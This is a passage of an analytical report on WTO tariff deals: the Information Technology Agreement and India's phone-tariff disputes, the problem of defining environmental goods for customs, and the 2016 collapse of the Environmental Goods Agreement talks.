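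The EU did not appeal, although the Appellate Body was still functioning then. In June 2011 the EU removed duties on many, but not all, set-top boxes and multifunction devices, according to *EU Relents on Duty Free Status for Technology Products* (2011), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The firm expected further litigation.

Conconi and Howse conclude that the ruling in effect expanded the ITA's list, so that goods developed from the listed ones should also trade freely. That goes further than the panel's reasoning, which protects a new product only if it still fits an old description. The European Commission's view was better supported. In a statement quoted by Business Recorder, the Commission said that the report "does not establish general principles" and that negotiation was the way to free more trade.

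### The expansion of 2015

A critical-mass deal does not need the agreement of small traders, but the main traders must still agree with each other. Participants in the ITA can add products only by consensus among themselves, and by 2010 they had added none. Talks on a longer list began in 2012. In a joint statement published by USTR (2015), the American and Chinese trade ministers credited guidance from Presidents Obama and Xi in 2013 and a bilateral understanding in November 2014. The participants settled the list in July 2015 and the timetable that December.

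The expansion abolishes tariffs on 201 more products, including touchscreens, satellite navigation equipment, games consoles and medical devices. The WTO's *Information Technology Agreement* (2016) values the annual trade in these products at 1.3 trillion dollars, nearly 10% of world trade in goods. The 53 members that negotiated the expansion accounted for about 90% of that trade, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2015). The negotiators made the expansion a separate deal, so participants in the first agreement could decline to join. Turkey, a founding participant, declined, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Turkey could have blocked the additions if they had been made to the original lists, which can be amended only by consensus.

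The 1996 agreement covers 203 products and now has 84 members, while its expansion has 56. According to the WTO's introductory page, *Information Technology Agreement*, the original agreement covered about 97% of world trade in its products when it had 82 participants. Viet Nam and Panama both asked to join the expansion in 2026. Panama, which was not in the original agreement when it began in 1997, already has duty-free access for its exports, so joining would not lower the tariffs they face. It hopes that committing itself to open trade will attract investors.

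The lists may soon need another update. At a WTO seminar in June 2026, China's ambassador asked members to study adding new products that support artificial intelligence, according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (焦 2026, *世贸组织研讨会聚焦信息技术协定支持人工智能发展*). The agreement already covers much of the hardware AI uses, including chips, computers and optical cables. The ambassador also complained about export controls, which the ITA does not limit. The agreement removes import duties and provides only for consultations about other barriers. Subsidies for chipmakers fall under separate rules.

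### India's duties on phones

India joined the ITA in 1997, but since 2014 it has gradually imposed duties of up to 20% on some of the goods it covers, including mobile phones and their parts, base stations and cables, according to EUbusiness. It has also been paying companies to expand electronics production at home. The EU brought a case against the duties in 2019, and Japan and Taiwan followed.

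India made two arguments. The first, as summarised by the Indian site Independent Directors Databank (2023), was similar to the EU's in 2010: India had never promised to remove tariffs on smartphones because they did not exist when it signed. The second was that it had made a clerical mistake. The World Customs Organization revises the HS codes every five or six years, and each WTO member must rewrite its schedule to match. *India — Tariff Treatment on Certain Goods*, from India's Department of Commerce, explains that India "inadvertently" entered zero tariffs for these products when it converted its schedule to the 2007 codes.

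The panels rejected both arguments in April 2023. India had committed to a zero rate in its certified schedule, and the panel in the EU's case found no mistake in the schedule. To change its commitment, India would have to negotiate with other members. This strictness makes tariff commitments valuable to exporters. It also means that a government can be bound on a product it never considered, which gives cautious governments a reason not to join such deals.

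In practice India has not had to comply. The EU and India first postponed the deadline for an appeal, and in December 2023 India appealed to the empty Appellate Body, according to Mondaq. In August 2026 an Indian minister told parliament that the three cases were among nine still pending against the country, according to Prokerala's *India currently defends nine trade disputes at WTO* (2026). India did abolish its duties on headphones and some power converters in February 2022, before the rulings.

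The MFN rule still entitles India's electronics to enter every participant's market duty-free. Under that rule, participants cannot withdraw this treatment from India alone unless the WTO authorises them to retaliate, which it cannot do while the appeals are pending. China, a third party in the earlier cases, has now brought its own. In June 2026 members set up a panel to examine India's tariffs on phones and on machines for making flat screens, along with its solar subsidies, according to ChinaTechNews' *WTO to Review Chinese Complaint Over India’s Solar, IT Measures* (2026). If India loses, it can block that ruling too by appealing to the Appellate Body, which is not functioning.

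## How governments decide which products count as environmental goods

The founders of the Information Technology Agreement could list most of its products by customs code because computers and chips already had their own codes, but environmental goods had no such category. At Doha in 2001, ministers told negotiators to reduce or eliminate tariffs on environmental goods without defining them, and a decade later members still disagreed about which products qualified.

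A tariff cut on environmental goods needs a definition that customs officers can apply at a port. The best-known definition, which the OECD and the EU's statistical agency published in 1999, covers goods and services that "measure, prevent, limit, minimise or correct environmental damage". According to the Asian Trade Centre's *The Devilishly Hard Job of Defining an Environmental Good*, the OECD released its list of such goods that year for research and statistics. The definition depends on what a product is for, but an officer inspecting a pump cannot see whether the buyer will install it in a sewage works or an oil refinery, and so cannot tell which tariff to charge.

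### What a customs code contains

The HS sorts goods mostly by material and function. In 8541.40, the code for solar cells until 2022, the first two digits give the chapter (electrical machinery), the first four the heading (semiconductor devices) and all six the subheading. Countries use the same six-digit codes and may add further digits of their own.

Countries subdivide six-digit product codes in different ways. In *Code Shift*, a report for IISD, Steenblik (2020) compared how countries classified solar water heaters, which then shared a six-digit code with heaters that burn gas or oil. China gave solar heaters their own eight-digit code, the United States a ten-digit one and Costa Rica a twelve-digit one. Switzerland divided the six-digit code by the heater's metal, New Zealand divided it by whether the heater held more than 200 litres, and Norway did not divide it.

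When negotiators want to include only some of the products under a six-digit customs code, they add an "ex-out", a description of those products, such as "solar water heaters". Each government must then either create a matching national code or cut the tariff on everything under the six-digit code.

In September 2012, the leaders of APEC's 21 economies promised to cut tariffs on environmental goods under 54 tariff codes to 5% or less by the end of 2015. They made heavy use of ex-outs, which single out particular products within a code. The list published by APEC (2012) shows that the codes also cover many other goods.

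| Code in 2012 | Environmental goods | Other goods under the code |
|---|---|---|
| 8541.40 | Solar cells and panels | Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) |
| 8421.21 | Filters for wastewater and drinking water | Water purifiers for industry and laboratories |
| 8411.82 | Large turbines that burn gas from landfills | Large turbines that burn natural gas |
| 9013.80 | Heliostats, the moving mirrors of some solar power plants | Optical devices with no code of their own |

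Governments could attach different ex-outs to the same code. Brunei's entry for gas turbines specified landfill gas, while Australia's suggested turbines that burn natural gas. A turbine could therefore count as an environmental good in one country but not in the other.

Nobody can measure exactly how much of the trade under these codes is environmental, because comparable world statistics stop at six digits. Steenblik estimates that solar cells and panels could easily have made up half of the trade under 8541.40, which averaged more than 50 billion dollars a year in the decade before 2018. At that share, a country that imports 200 million dollars' worth of goods under the code and abolishes a 5% duty gives up 10 million dollars in revenue, about 5 million of it on goods other than solar cells and panels. Including those other goods would do little environmental harm, since they include LEDs,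 and LED lamps use 90% less electricity than old light bulbs. Participants in the Information Technology Agreement had already abolished their tariffs on solar cells.

The problem is worse for the code that covers heliostats. *A Review of the APEC List of Environmental Goods* (Kuriyama, 2021) reports that APEC economies' exports of renewable energy products fell by 20% between 2012 and 2019, mainly because of heliostats. Exports under the heliostat code fell from about $80 billion to $42 billion. But heliostats serve a small branch of solar power, and the same code covered liquid crystal panels, so the drop much more likely came from flat screens. Without this code, exports of renewable energy products rose by about 1%. The paper warns that ex-outs may inflate the trade figures, but here they seem to have changed the main finding.

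### Three ideas of an environmental good

Governments have proposed three kinds of product, and each causes a different problem at the border.

| Kind of product | Examples | Problem for customs |
|---|---|---|
| Goods that treat or measure pollution, or produce clean energy | Sewage pipes, gas analysers, wind turbine towers | Many have ordinary uses too |
| Goods that are cleaner in use or disposal than their rivals | Efficient cars, biodegradable products | The answer depends on the rival and the user |
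| Goods made by cleaner methods | Organic apples, wood from well-managed forests | The officer cannot see the difference |

Pollution-control equipment is the least controversial kind of environmental good, but much of it also has non-environmental uses. Balineau and de Melo (2013), in *Removing Barriers to Trade on Environmental Goods*, give the example of pipes that can carry either treated water or natural gas. Some developing countries wanted to liberalize trade only in goods whose sole use is environmental. That rule would have kept the oil industry from benefiting, but it would also have excluded most of the equipment in a water treatment plant.

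Classifying goods that are cleaner in use requires comparing each product's environmental effects, from manufacture to disposal, with those of its substitutes. Brazil proposed biofuels, which it exports, although researchers question how much carbon they save. Japan proposed energy-efficient vehicles. This category also led to a quarrel over bicycles in later talks.

Goods are even harder to classify by production method. Steenblik notes that the Harmonized System (HS) distinguishes few manufactured goods by how they were made. Hand-woven rugs are an exception, because a trained customs officer can examine the weave. An officer cannot tell from a sheet of steel whether the mill ran on coal or wind power. A certificate could supply that information, and the European Communities (as the EU was then known at the WTO) offered to include goods with recognised eco-labels. But even they preferred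 labelled goods that did not qualify solely on production methods undetectable in the product.

Developing countries feared that if importing countries could discriminate by production method, they would also discriminate over labour conditions. WTO rules also limit a government's freedom to treat physically identical products differently. Negotiators therefore left off their lists goods that would qualify only because of how they were made. As a result, a solar panel from a factory that runs on coal gets the same tariff cut as one from a factory that runs on hydropower.

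### Lists, projects and bargaining

WTO members also disagreed about whether to use a list at all. Suppose a city orders $30 million of foreign pipes, pumps and sensors for a sewage works, and its country charges a 10% duty on them.

Nine members, including the EU, Japan and the United States, wanted an agreed list of goods on which everyone would abolish tariffs. If the list included pipes, a city that ordered them would save the duty, but so would an oil company. If members left pipes out because of the oil company, the city would pay the full duty. The main advantage of a list is that exporters know the rate in advance, and it stays the same when the city needs spare parts.

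India proposed that governments should approve environmental projects instead. The city would apply to a national authority, and if the authority approved the sewage works, everything the city ordered for it could enter at a reduced rate. The city would save up to 3 million dollars, while the oil company would still pay the duty. Argentina made a similar proposal. This approach solves the dual-use problem better than any list, and it suits a government that needs tariff revenue. But the reduced rate is temporary, so a replacement pump ten years later might face the full duty. Exporters could not predict which projects would qualify, and interest groups could lobby the authority. A government could also keep all its tariffs in place by approving no projects.

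Brazil preferred request-and-offer bargaining, in which each country asks others to cut tariffs on the products it wants to sell them, and the agreed cuts are then extended to all members under the MFN rule. Countries do not need to agree on a definition of environmental goods, because a product qualifies once two of them agree to a tariff cut on it. The method works only if each side has tariffs that the other wants cut. By 2010 rich countries' tariffs on a sample of 26 environmental goods averaged less than 1%, weighted by imports, so these countries had little to offer Brazil in return.

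In 2011 Australia, Colombia, Hong Kong, Norway and Singapore proposed combining these approaches. Every member would cut tariffs on a short core list, richer members would add products of their own choice, and further cuts could come through projects and bargaining. The proposal did not end the deadlock. India was right that a list cannot distinguish goods bought by a sewage works from the same goods bought by an oil company. But India's alternative let the importing government decide how much trade to free, which was roughly the situation when the talks began.

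### How much the lists overlap

The OECD compiled its list to analyse trade and tariffs. APEC drew up its first list in the late 1990s from products its members had nominated for early tariff cuts. An OECD working paper, *Environmental Goods*, found that the two lists shared less than 30% of their codes. The World Bank's 2007 list of climate-friendly goods was shorter. The Bank selected its 43 products from those that rich members had already proposed at the WTO.

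Thirteen WTO members, counting the EU as one, later submitted six lists to the Doha talks. Balineau and de Melo combined them into 411 product codes and found that no product appeared on all six lists and more than two-thirds appeared on only one. Even when two lists included the same product, their sponsors usually disagreed about which environmental problem it addressed. Saudi Arabia nominated 262 codes, including chemicals and plastic articles that it linked to carbon capture or efficient energy use.

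| List | Number of codes or products | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 1999 | 132 | Less than 30% in common with APEC's first list |
| APEC's first list, late 1990s | 104 | Less than 30% in common with the OECD list |
| World Bank, 2007 | 43 | Selected from rich members' WTO proposals |
| Combined WTO submissions, 2011 | 411 | No product on all six lists |
| Core list for the Doha talks, 2011 | 26 | 23 on the nine members' joint list |
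| APEC, 2012 | 54 | All on the combined WTO list, eight on the core list |

The core list and APEC's list overlap little, even though governments drew them up within about a year of each other and several took part in both. Solar cells, wind turbines and large gas turbines are on both lists. Thermostats and heat exchangers are only on the core list, and waste incinerators are only on APEC's.

APEC agreed on a list when the WTO could not. Its ministers settled it after two days of talks that included "bickering over which products should qualify", according to *'Green' products trade gains momentum in APEC* (2012), a news report. The promise to cut tariffs on the listed goods was voluntary. It applied to the tariffs that economies actually charged and did not affect their positions at the WTO. Most economies had to do little to meet it. Kuriyama's figures for 2020 show that only Chile and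 Indonesia had average tariffs above 5% on the listed goods. Indonesia made its cuts in early 2021, more than five years late, and Chile and Thailand were still working on theirs that October.

World trade in the listed products grew by 6.4% between 2012 and 2019, compared with 1.9% for all goods. Kuriyama mentions tariff cuts, environmental laws and better technology as possible reasons. Balineau and de Melo's evidence from 1996 to 2010 suggests that tariff cuts have only a small effect. They looked at cases in which a country cut its tariff on a core-list product by at least five percentage points. Imports were on average 50% to 100% higher afterwards, but imports of products without such a cut grew almost as fast, and the difference was not statistically significant.

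### Whose products the lists favoured

The US Trade Representative's office presented the 2012 list under the heading "Promoting Exports, Creating Jobs" as well as green growth.

 

USTR's *APEC List of Environmental Goods* describes the list as a contribution to the Obama administration's export goals. Governments often promote trade deals at home this way, but the description suggests that officials considered export interests when choosing products. APEC members accounted for 70% of world exports of the goods on their list.

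Balineau and de Melo used the Doha submissions to test the export motive. They count a country as having an export advantage in a product if the product makes up a larger share of that country's exports than of world exports. If shirts make up 2% of a country's exports and 1% of the world's, the country has an advantage in shirts.

| Member | Export advantage, share of all products | Export advantage, share of the 411 environmental products |
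|---|---|---|
| European Union | 45% | 68% |
| United States | 37% | 52% |
| Japan | 23% | 42% |
| China | 40% | 34% |
| India | 30% | 23% |

The EU, the United States and Japan submitted products for the list, while China and India did not. If members had drawn the 411 products at random, the two columns would be about equal, but the list favours the three that helped to write it. This supports the developing countries' complaint that the list held little for their exporters.

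But the figures do not prove that negotiators picked products because their firms exported them. Rich countries have had strict pollution laws for longer, and their firms learned to make the equipment those laws required. A list of pollution equipment chosen without regard to exports would therefore still favour rich countries. Balineau and de Melo tested whether export advantage affected which of the 411 products each member nominated, and found no consistent effect. Saudi Arabia, for example, had an export advantage in only 5% of the goods it proposed.

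The evidence that members protected their own industries is stronger. The EU, Japan, the United States, Canada and Taiwan were less likely to list a product if their tariff on it was higher. In 118 cases, a member's tariff on one of the 411 products was at least three times its average tariff, and members nominated the product in only 22 of those cases. They mostly offered to remove tariffs that were already close to zero. Developing countries had higher tariffs on these goods, so they would have made most of the real cuts.

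### Keeping a list up to date

The 2022 edition of the HS, from the World Customs Organization (WCO), made some ex-outs unnecessary. It gave separate codes to LEDs (8541.41), loose solar cells (8541.42), assembled panels (8541.43) and solar water heaters. A government can now cut its tariff on solar panels alone without writing a national definition, and statisticians can measure trade in them.

The next edition takes effect on 1 January 2028, after a review that the pandemic stretched to six years. It adds 428 subheadings and deletes 172, according to the WCO's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028*. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025) mentions heat pumps and e-bikes among the products the new edition affects. In 2020, Steenblik asked for separate codes for the most efficient heat pumps, so a successful request can take eight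 years to take effect.

National codes can change much faster. EU officials discussed new codes for wind turbine blades, turbine towers and hydrogen fuel cell generators in March 2025, according to EY's *Minutes of the 266th meeting of the Customs Code Committee*, and the codes appeared in the EU's 2026 schedule. But these codes apply only in the EU, so a trade deal that covered turbine blades would still need an ex-out for other countries.

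Even when new customs codes appear, governments still have to update a list of environmental goods. In a submission to the Doha talks, New Zealand cited a 1998 OECD estimate that half of the environmental goods likely to be in use within a decade did not yet exist. A fixed list would soon miss many new products, as the Information Technology Agreement's list did. A review clause lets governments add products, but each addition reopens the argument about what counts as an environmental good. For example, Kuriyama suggests adding hydrogen compressors to APEC's list, while acknowledging that producers still make most hydrogen from fossil fuels.

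Removing a product is harder. The 2011 core list included ballasts, which regulate the current in fluorescent lights, but LEDs have since been replacing those lights. Gas turbines looked clean beside coal plants in 2012, but by the start of 2018 the price of solar panels had fallen from about 2.50 dollars per watt to 0.30. APEC economies could drop gas turbines from their voluntary list and raise the tariff again, within their WTO limits. A government with a zero tariff in its WTO schedule could not raise it alone, as WTO dispute panels told India in the phone cases, so the commitment would also cover products that no longer help the environment.

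## The Environmental Goods Agreement talks of 2014 to 2016 and their collapse

The WTO's full membership never agreed on a list of environmental goods, so a smaller group tried to write its own. On 24 January 2014, 14 members, counting the EU as one, announced that they would negotiate to abolish tariffs on such goods. They opened the talks on 8 July, according to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Environmental Goods Agreement (under negotiation)*. The Environmental Goods Agreement would be modelled on the Information Technology Agreement. It would take effect once its participants accounted for a critical mass of trade in the listed goods, and the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule would extend its zero tariffs to every WTO member.

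The original group accounted for 86% of trade in environmental goods, according to a note by the law firm Akin Gump, *Group of WTO Members Launches Negotiations to Liberalize Trade in Environmental Goods* (2014). It included China, Japan and the United States, but Brazil, India and Indonesia stayed out. Israel, Turkey, Iceland and Liechtenstein later joined, bringing the number of participants to 18. These 18 represented 46 WTO members, because the EU and each of its 28 member states belong to the organisation.

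### How the list shrank

Participants started from APEC's 54 products and worked through one category of goods at a time, such as air pollution control or waste management. They reportedly nominated some 650 products, mostly by March 2015, and then began removing those that others would not accept. In December 2015 the chair, Andrew Robb of Australia, saw "a high degree of convergence" (IISD, 2015). In August 2016, participants agreed to speed up the talks on the basis of a draft with 304 tariff lines, according to *No deal at EGA pluri talks, no date for resumption either* (Raja, 2016).

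The fullest account of the talks is *Environmental Goods Agreement*, a 2021 report by CSIS, a Washington research institute that interviewed negotiators and other experts. It puts the list's largest size at 411 products, but that was the number in the earlier Doha submissions. The 304 lines fell into ten categories and included fishing nets that let sea turtles escape, softwood, and mufflers that fit both wind turbines and aircraft.

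The talks did not require anyone to show that a product helped the environment. In 2005 the EU had proposed choosing goods by their environmental effects from manufacture to disposal. Musch and De Ville (2019) report in *Paradigms in the trade–climate nexus* that the European Commission's trade department later called such an assessment unfeasible, although Transport & Environment, a small Brussels campaign group, managed to do one. CSIS cites an advocacy group's finding that only 16 of the nominated tariff lines had a clear environmental benefit, while most were neutral and about 11% were harmful.

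### The weekend of 3 and 4 December 2016

US negotiators had used China's G20 presidency to set December 2016 as the deadline. After a week of talks among officials, ministers met in Geneva on Saturday 3 December. Michael Froman, the US Trade Representative, and Cecilia Malmström, the EU's trade commissioner, chaired the meeting. Ministers considered three lists.

| List | When it appeared | Reaction |
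|---|---|---|
| From Andrew Martin of Australia, who chaired the negotiations | Just before the ministers met | China called it unbalanced |
| From Froman and Malmström | Sunday morning | Malmström said most countries could live with it; China refused |
| From China, with 231 products | About 11 a.m. on Sunday | Others said it changed too much to absorb that day |

Malmström blamed China for the failure. *European Union and China Stumble on Bicycle Imports, Environmental Products* (2016), a Reuters report published by Fortune, quotes her as saying that China had brought in "totally new elements" very late. Michael Punke, the US ambassador to the WTO, said that "not all participants were ready to contribute to success". Turkey's economy minister, who had no obvious stake in the dispute between China and the EU, also complained that nobody had been able to study the Chinese list.

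China's chief negotiator, Vice Minister Wang Shouwen, gave a different account in China Daily's *China makes positive contributions to WTO negotiation on environmental products* (2016). He said the first two lists had already failed and China wrote the third within two hours to break the deadlock. The 11 a.m. time comes from an unnamed senior negotiator in The Christian Science Monitor's *US, China, EU couldn't agree on what "environmental goods" should get lower*, an Associated Press report. If both accounts are right, the co-chairs' list was only a few hours old when China's arrived.

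The accounts disagree mainly about how close the other participants were to a deal. The senior negotiator said they had already settled many points. But Raja quotes trade officials who said that some countries' priorities were others' red lines, and several of those disputes did not involve China. For example, Canada and New Zealand disagreed with Japan and Taiwan over lumber, and the United States also had concerns about Canada's wood products.

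China wanted to add about 30 products, including refrigerators and energy-saving vacuum cleaners, and to remove eight that mattered to American exporters, according to Chicken Farmers of Canada's *Ministers Fail to Reach Agreement on EGA, Cite Good Progress* (2016), a newsletter that follows WTO talks for Canadian farmers. CSIS says the products missing from China's list included gas turbines, certain electric motors, gas controls and parts of polysilicon solar panels.

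The organisers cancelled the Sunday press conference. In USTR's *Statement of Ambassador Michael Froman and Commissioner Cecilia Malmstrom on WTO Environmental* (2016), the co-chairs said participants would "return to capitals to consider next steps" but gave no date for another meeting.

### Bicycles

China wanted the agreement to cover bicycles and all their parts, and the EU refused. Switzerland had also nominated whole bicycles, and Australia, Israel and Taiwan supported including various parts, so Malmström exaggerated when she said that bicycles had become "totemic" for China and for nobody else. In the United States, the bicycle industry lobbied for including both whole bicycles and parts, according to Bicycle Retailer's *Environmental Goods Agreement negotiations stall* (2016).

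The EU had charged anti-dumping duties on Chinese bicycles since 1993, at first 30.6% and later 48.5%, on top of its ordinary tariff. CSIS reports that the EU's bicycle industry employed about 90,000 people in some 800 small and medium-sized firms. According to a Commission report, the industry would not have existed without the anti-dumping duties.

But the agreement would have left those duties in place, since it covered only ordinary tariffs. *The role of an Environmental Goods Agreement in the quest to improve* (de Melo and Solleder, 2019) gives an average ordinary tariff of 14.6% on bicycles and parts. At that rate, a European shop importing a Chinese bicycle worth 200 euros would pay 29 euros in ordinary tariff, plus 97 euros in anti-dumping duty at 48.5%. The agreement would have cut the shop's total cost from 326 to 297 euros, or 9%. For the same bicycle from a country that faces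 no anti-dumping duty, the cost would have fallen from 229 to 200 euros, or 13%.

Listing bicycles would therefore have helped China's competitors proportionally more than China. European makers still had reason to object, because the EU has to renew its anti-dumping duties periodically and a future Commission might not do so, whereas a zero tariff in a WTO schedule is very hard to reverse.

An EU negotiator told CSIS that the EU might have given way, particularly on bicycle parts, if China had moved on other issues. The EU's refusal to treat bicycles as an environmental good looked like plain protectionism to the Chinese side. The refusal is hard to defend on environmental grounds, and Musch and De Ville found that even the Commission's environment department did not contest it.

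### Slower cuts and protection against free riders

The United States wanted participants to abolish most tariffs as soon as the agreement took effect, with caps on how many could remain for three, five or seven years. China wanted to phase out the tariffs on 40% of the products over five or seven years. Its tariff on biogas water heaters was 35%. If China cut this tariff in eight equal steps over seven years, starting the day the agreement took effect, it would still be 17.5% after three years.

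China also proposed letting developing countries keep tariffs of up to 5% on up to 5% of the products. The exemption would have covered Costa Rica, Turkey and China itself. De Melo and Solleder report that China asked to keep a 5% tariff on 11 tariff lines and that the others refused. The two accounts are consistent, since 5% of the 231 products on China's list is between 11 and 12.

Participants also disagreed about the critical-mass threshold, and drafts gave both 80% and 90%. China supported 90% and wanted to count imports as well as exports, a test that CSIS says would have forced India to join. China also proposed a "snapback", which would let participants restore their tariffs if trade among themselves fell below 70% of world trade in the listed products and a non-participant had at least 3%.

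The snapback would be easier to trigger than it looks. Suppose participants account for a share s of both world imports and world exports, and buy from outsiders in proportion to what outsiders sell. Trade among participants is then

s²

of world trade. At 90% coverage that is 81%, but at 80% it is only 64%, which is already below the limit. In 2021 CSIS recommended that the United States accept an 80% threshold together with the 70% snapback. If the clause worked as CSIS describes it, any participant could have restored its tariffs on the first day, provided that one outsider had 3% of the trade.

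Of the countries outside the talks, India worried participants most, though they had more to fear from the growth of its exports than from their size at the time. CUTS International's *CUTS Comments on Trade Sustainability Impact Assessment on the Environmental Goods Agreement* (2016) puts India's exports of environmental goods at 5.2 billion dollars in 2012, ten times the figure for 2001. That was about 0.5 per cent of the trillion dollars of trade that the agreement was supposed to cover, though the two figures may rest on different lists of goods.

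India's reasons for staying out appear in an analysis by its Export-Import Bank, cited by CSIS. The analysis concluded that India could benefit without joining, that most buyers of its green goods were not participants, and that membership would threaten its own producers. CUTS, a research and advocacy group with Indian roots, partly disagrees about the buyers, since it counts three participants, the United States, China and Australia, among the important ones. It also argues that India relies on tariffs because it uses fewer non-tariff barriers than rich countries, so it would give up more of its protection in a deal that covered only tariffs.

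### What the agreement was worth

Press reports valued the trade at about a trillion dollars a year, but tariffs on it were already low. De Melo and Solleder calculated average tariffs for 2015 using the combined list from the Doha talks, since participants never agreed on a final one. The last column covers a separate list of goods that do less environmental damage than competing products when people make, use or discard them.

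| Average tariff, per cent | All goods | Combined Doha list | Less damaging goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 7.8 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| South Korea | 5.8 | 2.3 | 10.5 |
| United States | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| European Union | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Japan | 2.7 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Average of 16 participants | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Other methods give higher but still small averages for the combined list, up to 3.4% in CSIS's report. De Melo and Solleder say the talks covered only "crumbs" because negotiators had again left out goods on which their own tariffs were high.

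The expected gains were modest. CSIS cites estimates that the agreement would have increased trade in environmental goods by 24 billion dollars, or roughly 2.4% of the trade covered. It also cites a study that found China's exports alone would have risen by 27 billion dollars, so the studies must have used different lists of goods or different methods. According to CSIS, the European Commission concluded in its assessment that the agreement would have no broad economic effect because tariffs were already low, though some products and countries would have gained more.

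The countries with the most to gain from cheaper imports stayed out. De Melo and Solleder estimate that abolishing tariffs on environmental goods would raise low-income countries' imports of them by 15%, compared with 1% for high-income countries. But the governments that stayed out would have lost tariff revenue by joining, and few had pollution laws strict enough to create much demand for the equipment.

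The effect on emissions would have been small too. De Melo and Solleder cite a study of American households, which found that switching to more efficient light bulbs would save 238 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. They compare this with 120% of the emissions from coal in Maine, but Maine burns hardly any coal. If all the electricity came from coal, at about a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the saving would be 0.24 million tonnes, while the world emits more than 35 billion tonnes a year. Light bulbs in one country are only part of what the agreement would have changed, but even a saving a hundred times larger would be less than 0.1% of world emissions.

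According to de Melo and Solleder, the same study put the households' financial savings at 485 million dollars a year. CSIS gives 845 million for what appears to be the same estimate, so one of them has probably transposed the digits. Either way, the savings come to less than ten dollars per household.

In an earlier paper, *The EGA Negotiations*, de Melo and Solleder conclude that even a successful tariff deal would have done too little to help limit climate change. They wanted one mainly to build trust for later talks on non-tariff barriers and environmental services, such as wastewater treatment.

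### Why the talks failed

The public record supports several explanations, and each points to evidence that would help to confirm it.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A quarrel over a few products | A Chinese offer to sign if the EU accepted bicycles |
| The US election | Chinese instructions that hardened after 8 November 2016 |
| China never wanted a deal | Instructions from before the election to avoid one |
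| Fear of free riders | Chinese concessions on products that depended on the threshold or snapback |
| A bargain limited to tariffs | A proposed trade of products for services or other concessions, which the agenda ruled out |
| Tariffs too low to matter | Governments turning down compromises because they saw little to gain |

Most of this evidence, if it exists, is in government files, but statements made at the time make some explanations more plausible than others.

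A concession on bicycles alone would probably not have closed the gap between China's list and the 304-line draft, although everyone CSIS interviewed named bicycles as the core issue. China's list was 73 products shorter than the draft. It left out goods that mattered to the United States and added goods that troubled the EU.

Donald Trump won the US election between the last two rounds. Some of CSIS's sources thought China responded to the result by asking for more because it saw its last chance to get good terms before Barack Obama left office. Others thought it asked for things it knew the other parties would refuse because it wanted to avoid a deal that the next administration would reopen. An EU trade official took a view similar to the second, telling Musch and De Ville that China's late list was "an elegant way to stop the process, but appear to be proactive".

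These are guesses by China's negotiating partners. They also noticed that China had sent a vice minister instead of its commerce minister, but a government can send a less senior official for many reasons. Chade (2016) also points to China's plan to claim market economy status on 11 December, a week after the meeting. That status would have made it harder for other countries to impose anti-dumping duties on Chinese goods. The timing may help explain why a product subject to such duties became a symbol, though it does not show that China linked the two.

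Trump's election made compromise less attractive for everyone. The deal needed participants that accounted for 90% of world trade, so it could not survive without the United States, and nobody knew whether Trump would carry it out. The election cannot be the whole explanation, though, because CSIS's sources describe Chinese reluctance from the start.

Fear of free riders seems to have been less important than disagreement over the product list. The threshold was unsettled, and China cared about it. But when the chairs, the EU and China gave details that weekend, they all talked about products. Froman and Malmström also said they had issued documents to "stabilize the text", which suggests that the rules were closer to agreement than the list.

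Musch and De Ville stress how narrow the agenda had become. Ministers at Doha had called for cuts in non-tariff barriers and freer trade in services as well as goods, and developing countries had asked for help in acquiring technology. By 2016 the talks covered only tariffs, and the EU had secured just a plan to discuss the other barriers later. That left fewer ways to compensate a government that lost on one product. But a year earlier many of the same participants had settled the expansion of the Information Technology Agreement, which was also limited to tariffs, so the narrow agenda alone can't have caused the failure.

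Unequal tariffs are a more likely explanation for the collapse than low tariffs alone, since a government with little to give up should find it easier to sign. On the combined list, China would have had to eliminate tariffs averaging 6.1%, while the EU and the United States would have removed less than one percentage point. Bicycles were among the few goods on which both the EU (14.6%) and the United States (9.7%) had substantial tariffs. Without bicycles on the list, China would have gained much less in return for making most of the cuts.

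This account fits China's demands for slower cuts, exemptions and more consumer goods. It would be wrong if the final lists showed that China had also rejected products on which its partners' tariffs were high. It also assumes that China saw its own tariff cuts as a loss. NFTC's *New Study Details the Impact of an Environmental Goods Agreement on China* presents a study, prepared for an American business coalition, that found those cuts would help China's economy and environment. The quarrel over the lists ended the meeting, but the unequal tariffs probably made that quarrel hard to settle, and the election left almost no time to try again.

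### Attempts to restart the talks

Malmström said on the Sunday that all delegations wanted to conclude the deal in 2017. Raja reports in *EGA participants call for stalled talks to resume* that 11 of the 18 participants spoke about the talks at the WTO's Committee on Trade and Environment in June 2017, and that a number of them called for a restart. Japan co-sponsored a symposium in Beijing the same year. But the Trump administration took no clear position, and Robert Lighthizer, its trade representative, disliked tariff deals that let outsiders benefit without making concessions in return. EU officials told Musch and De Ville that China was holding on to "unrealistic demands".

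Joe Biden's election removed one obstacle to reviving the talks. In 2021 a group of Republicans and a group of Democrats in Congress separately asked his administration to reopen them, and the US Chamber of Commerce supported the idea. Katherine Tai, Biden's trade representative, promised only to consult interested parties. Many of the experts CSIS interviewed that year doubted that new talks were feasible.

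CSIS proposed starting with a short list of goods aimed at the largest sources of greenhouse gases. The list left out bicycles, lithium-ion batteries and solar panel components because they would provoke the same fights. The United States had put 30% tariffs on imported solar panels in 2018, and CSIS could hardly imagine it letting Chinese panels in duty-free. A short list would be easier to agree on, but tariffs on most of its goods were already low, and it would omit some of the goods people most readily recognise as environmental.

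Participants have never formally abandoned the agreement. WTO Plurilaterals, a site that tracks deals among some WTO members, still listed the negotiations as suspended in 2026 on its page *The Environmental Goods Agreement (EGA)*. A working group of a voluntary WTO forum on trade and the environment now discusses environmental goods, according to World Trade Scanner's *MC14 Environmental Sustainability Package Nears Completion as Participants Put Final Touches* (2026).

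## Environmental work at the WTO and outside it since 2016

After the environmental goods talks collapsed, no other WTO negotiation replaced them. Members that wanted to keep working on trade and the environment set up voluntary groups at the WTO, which produce studies and recommendations but no obligations. Four small economies (Costa Rica, Iceland, New Zealand and Switzerland) wrote a binding treaty outside the organisation. They signed it in November 2024, but it still needs one more ratification to enter into force.

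### Three groups without obligations

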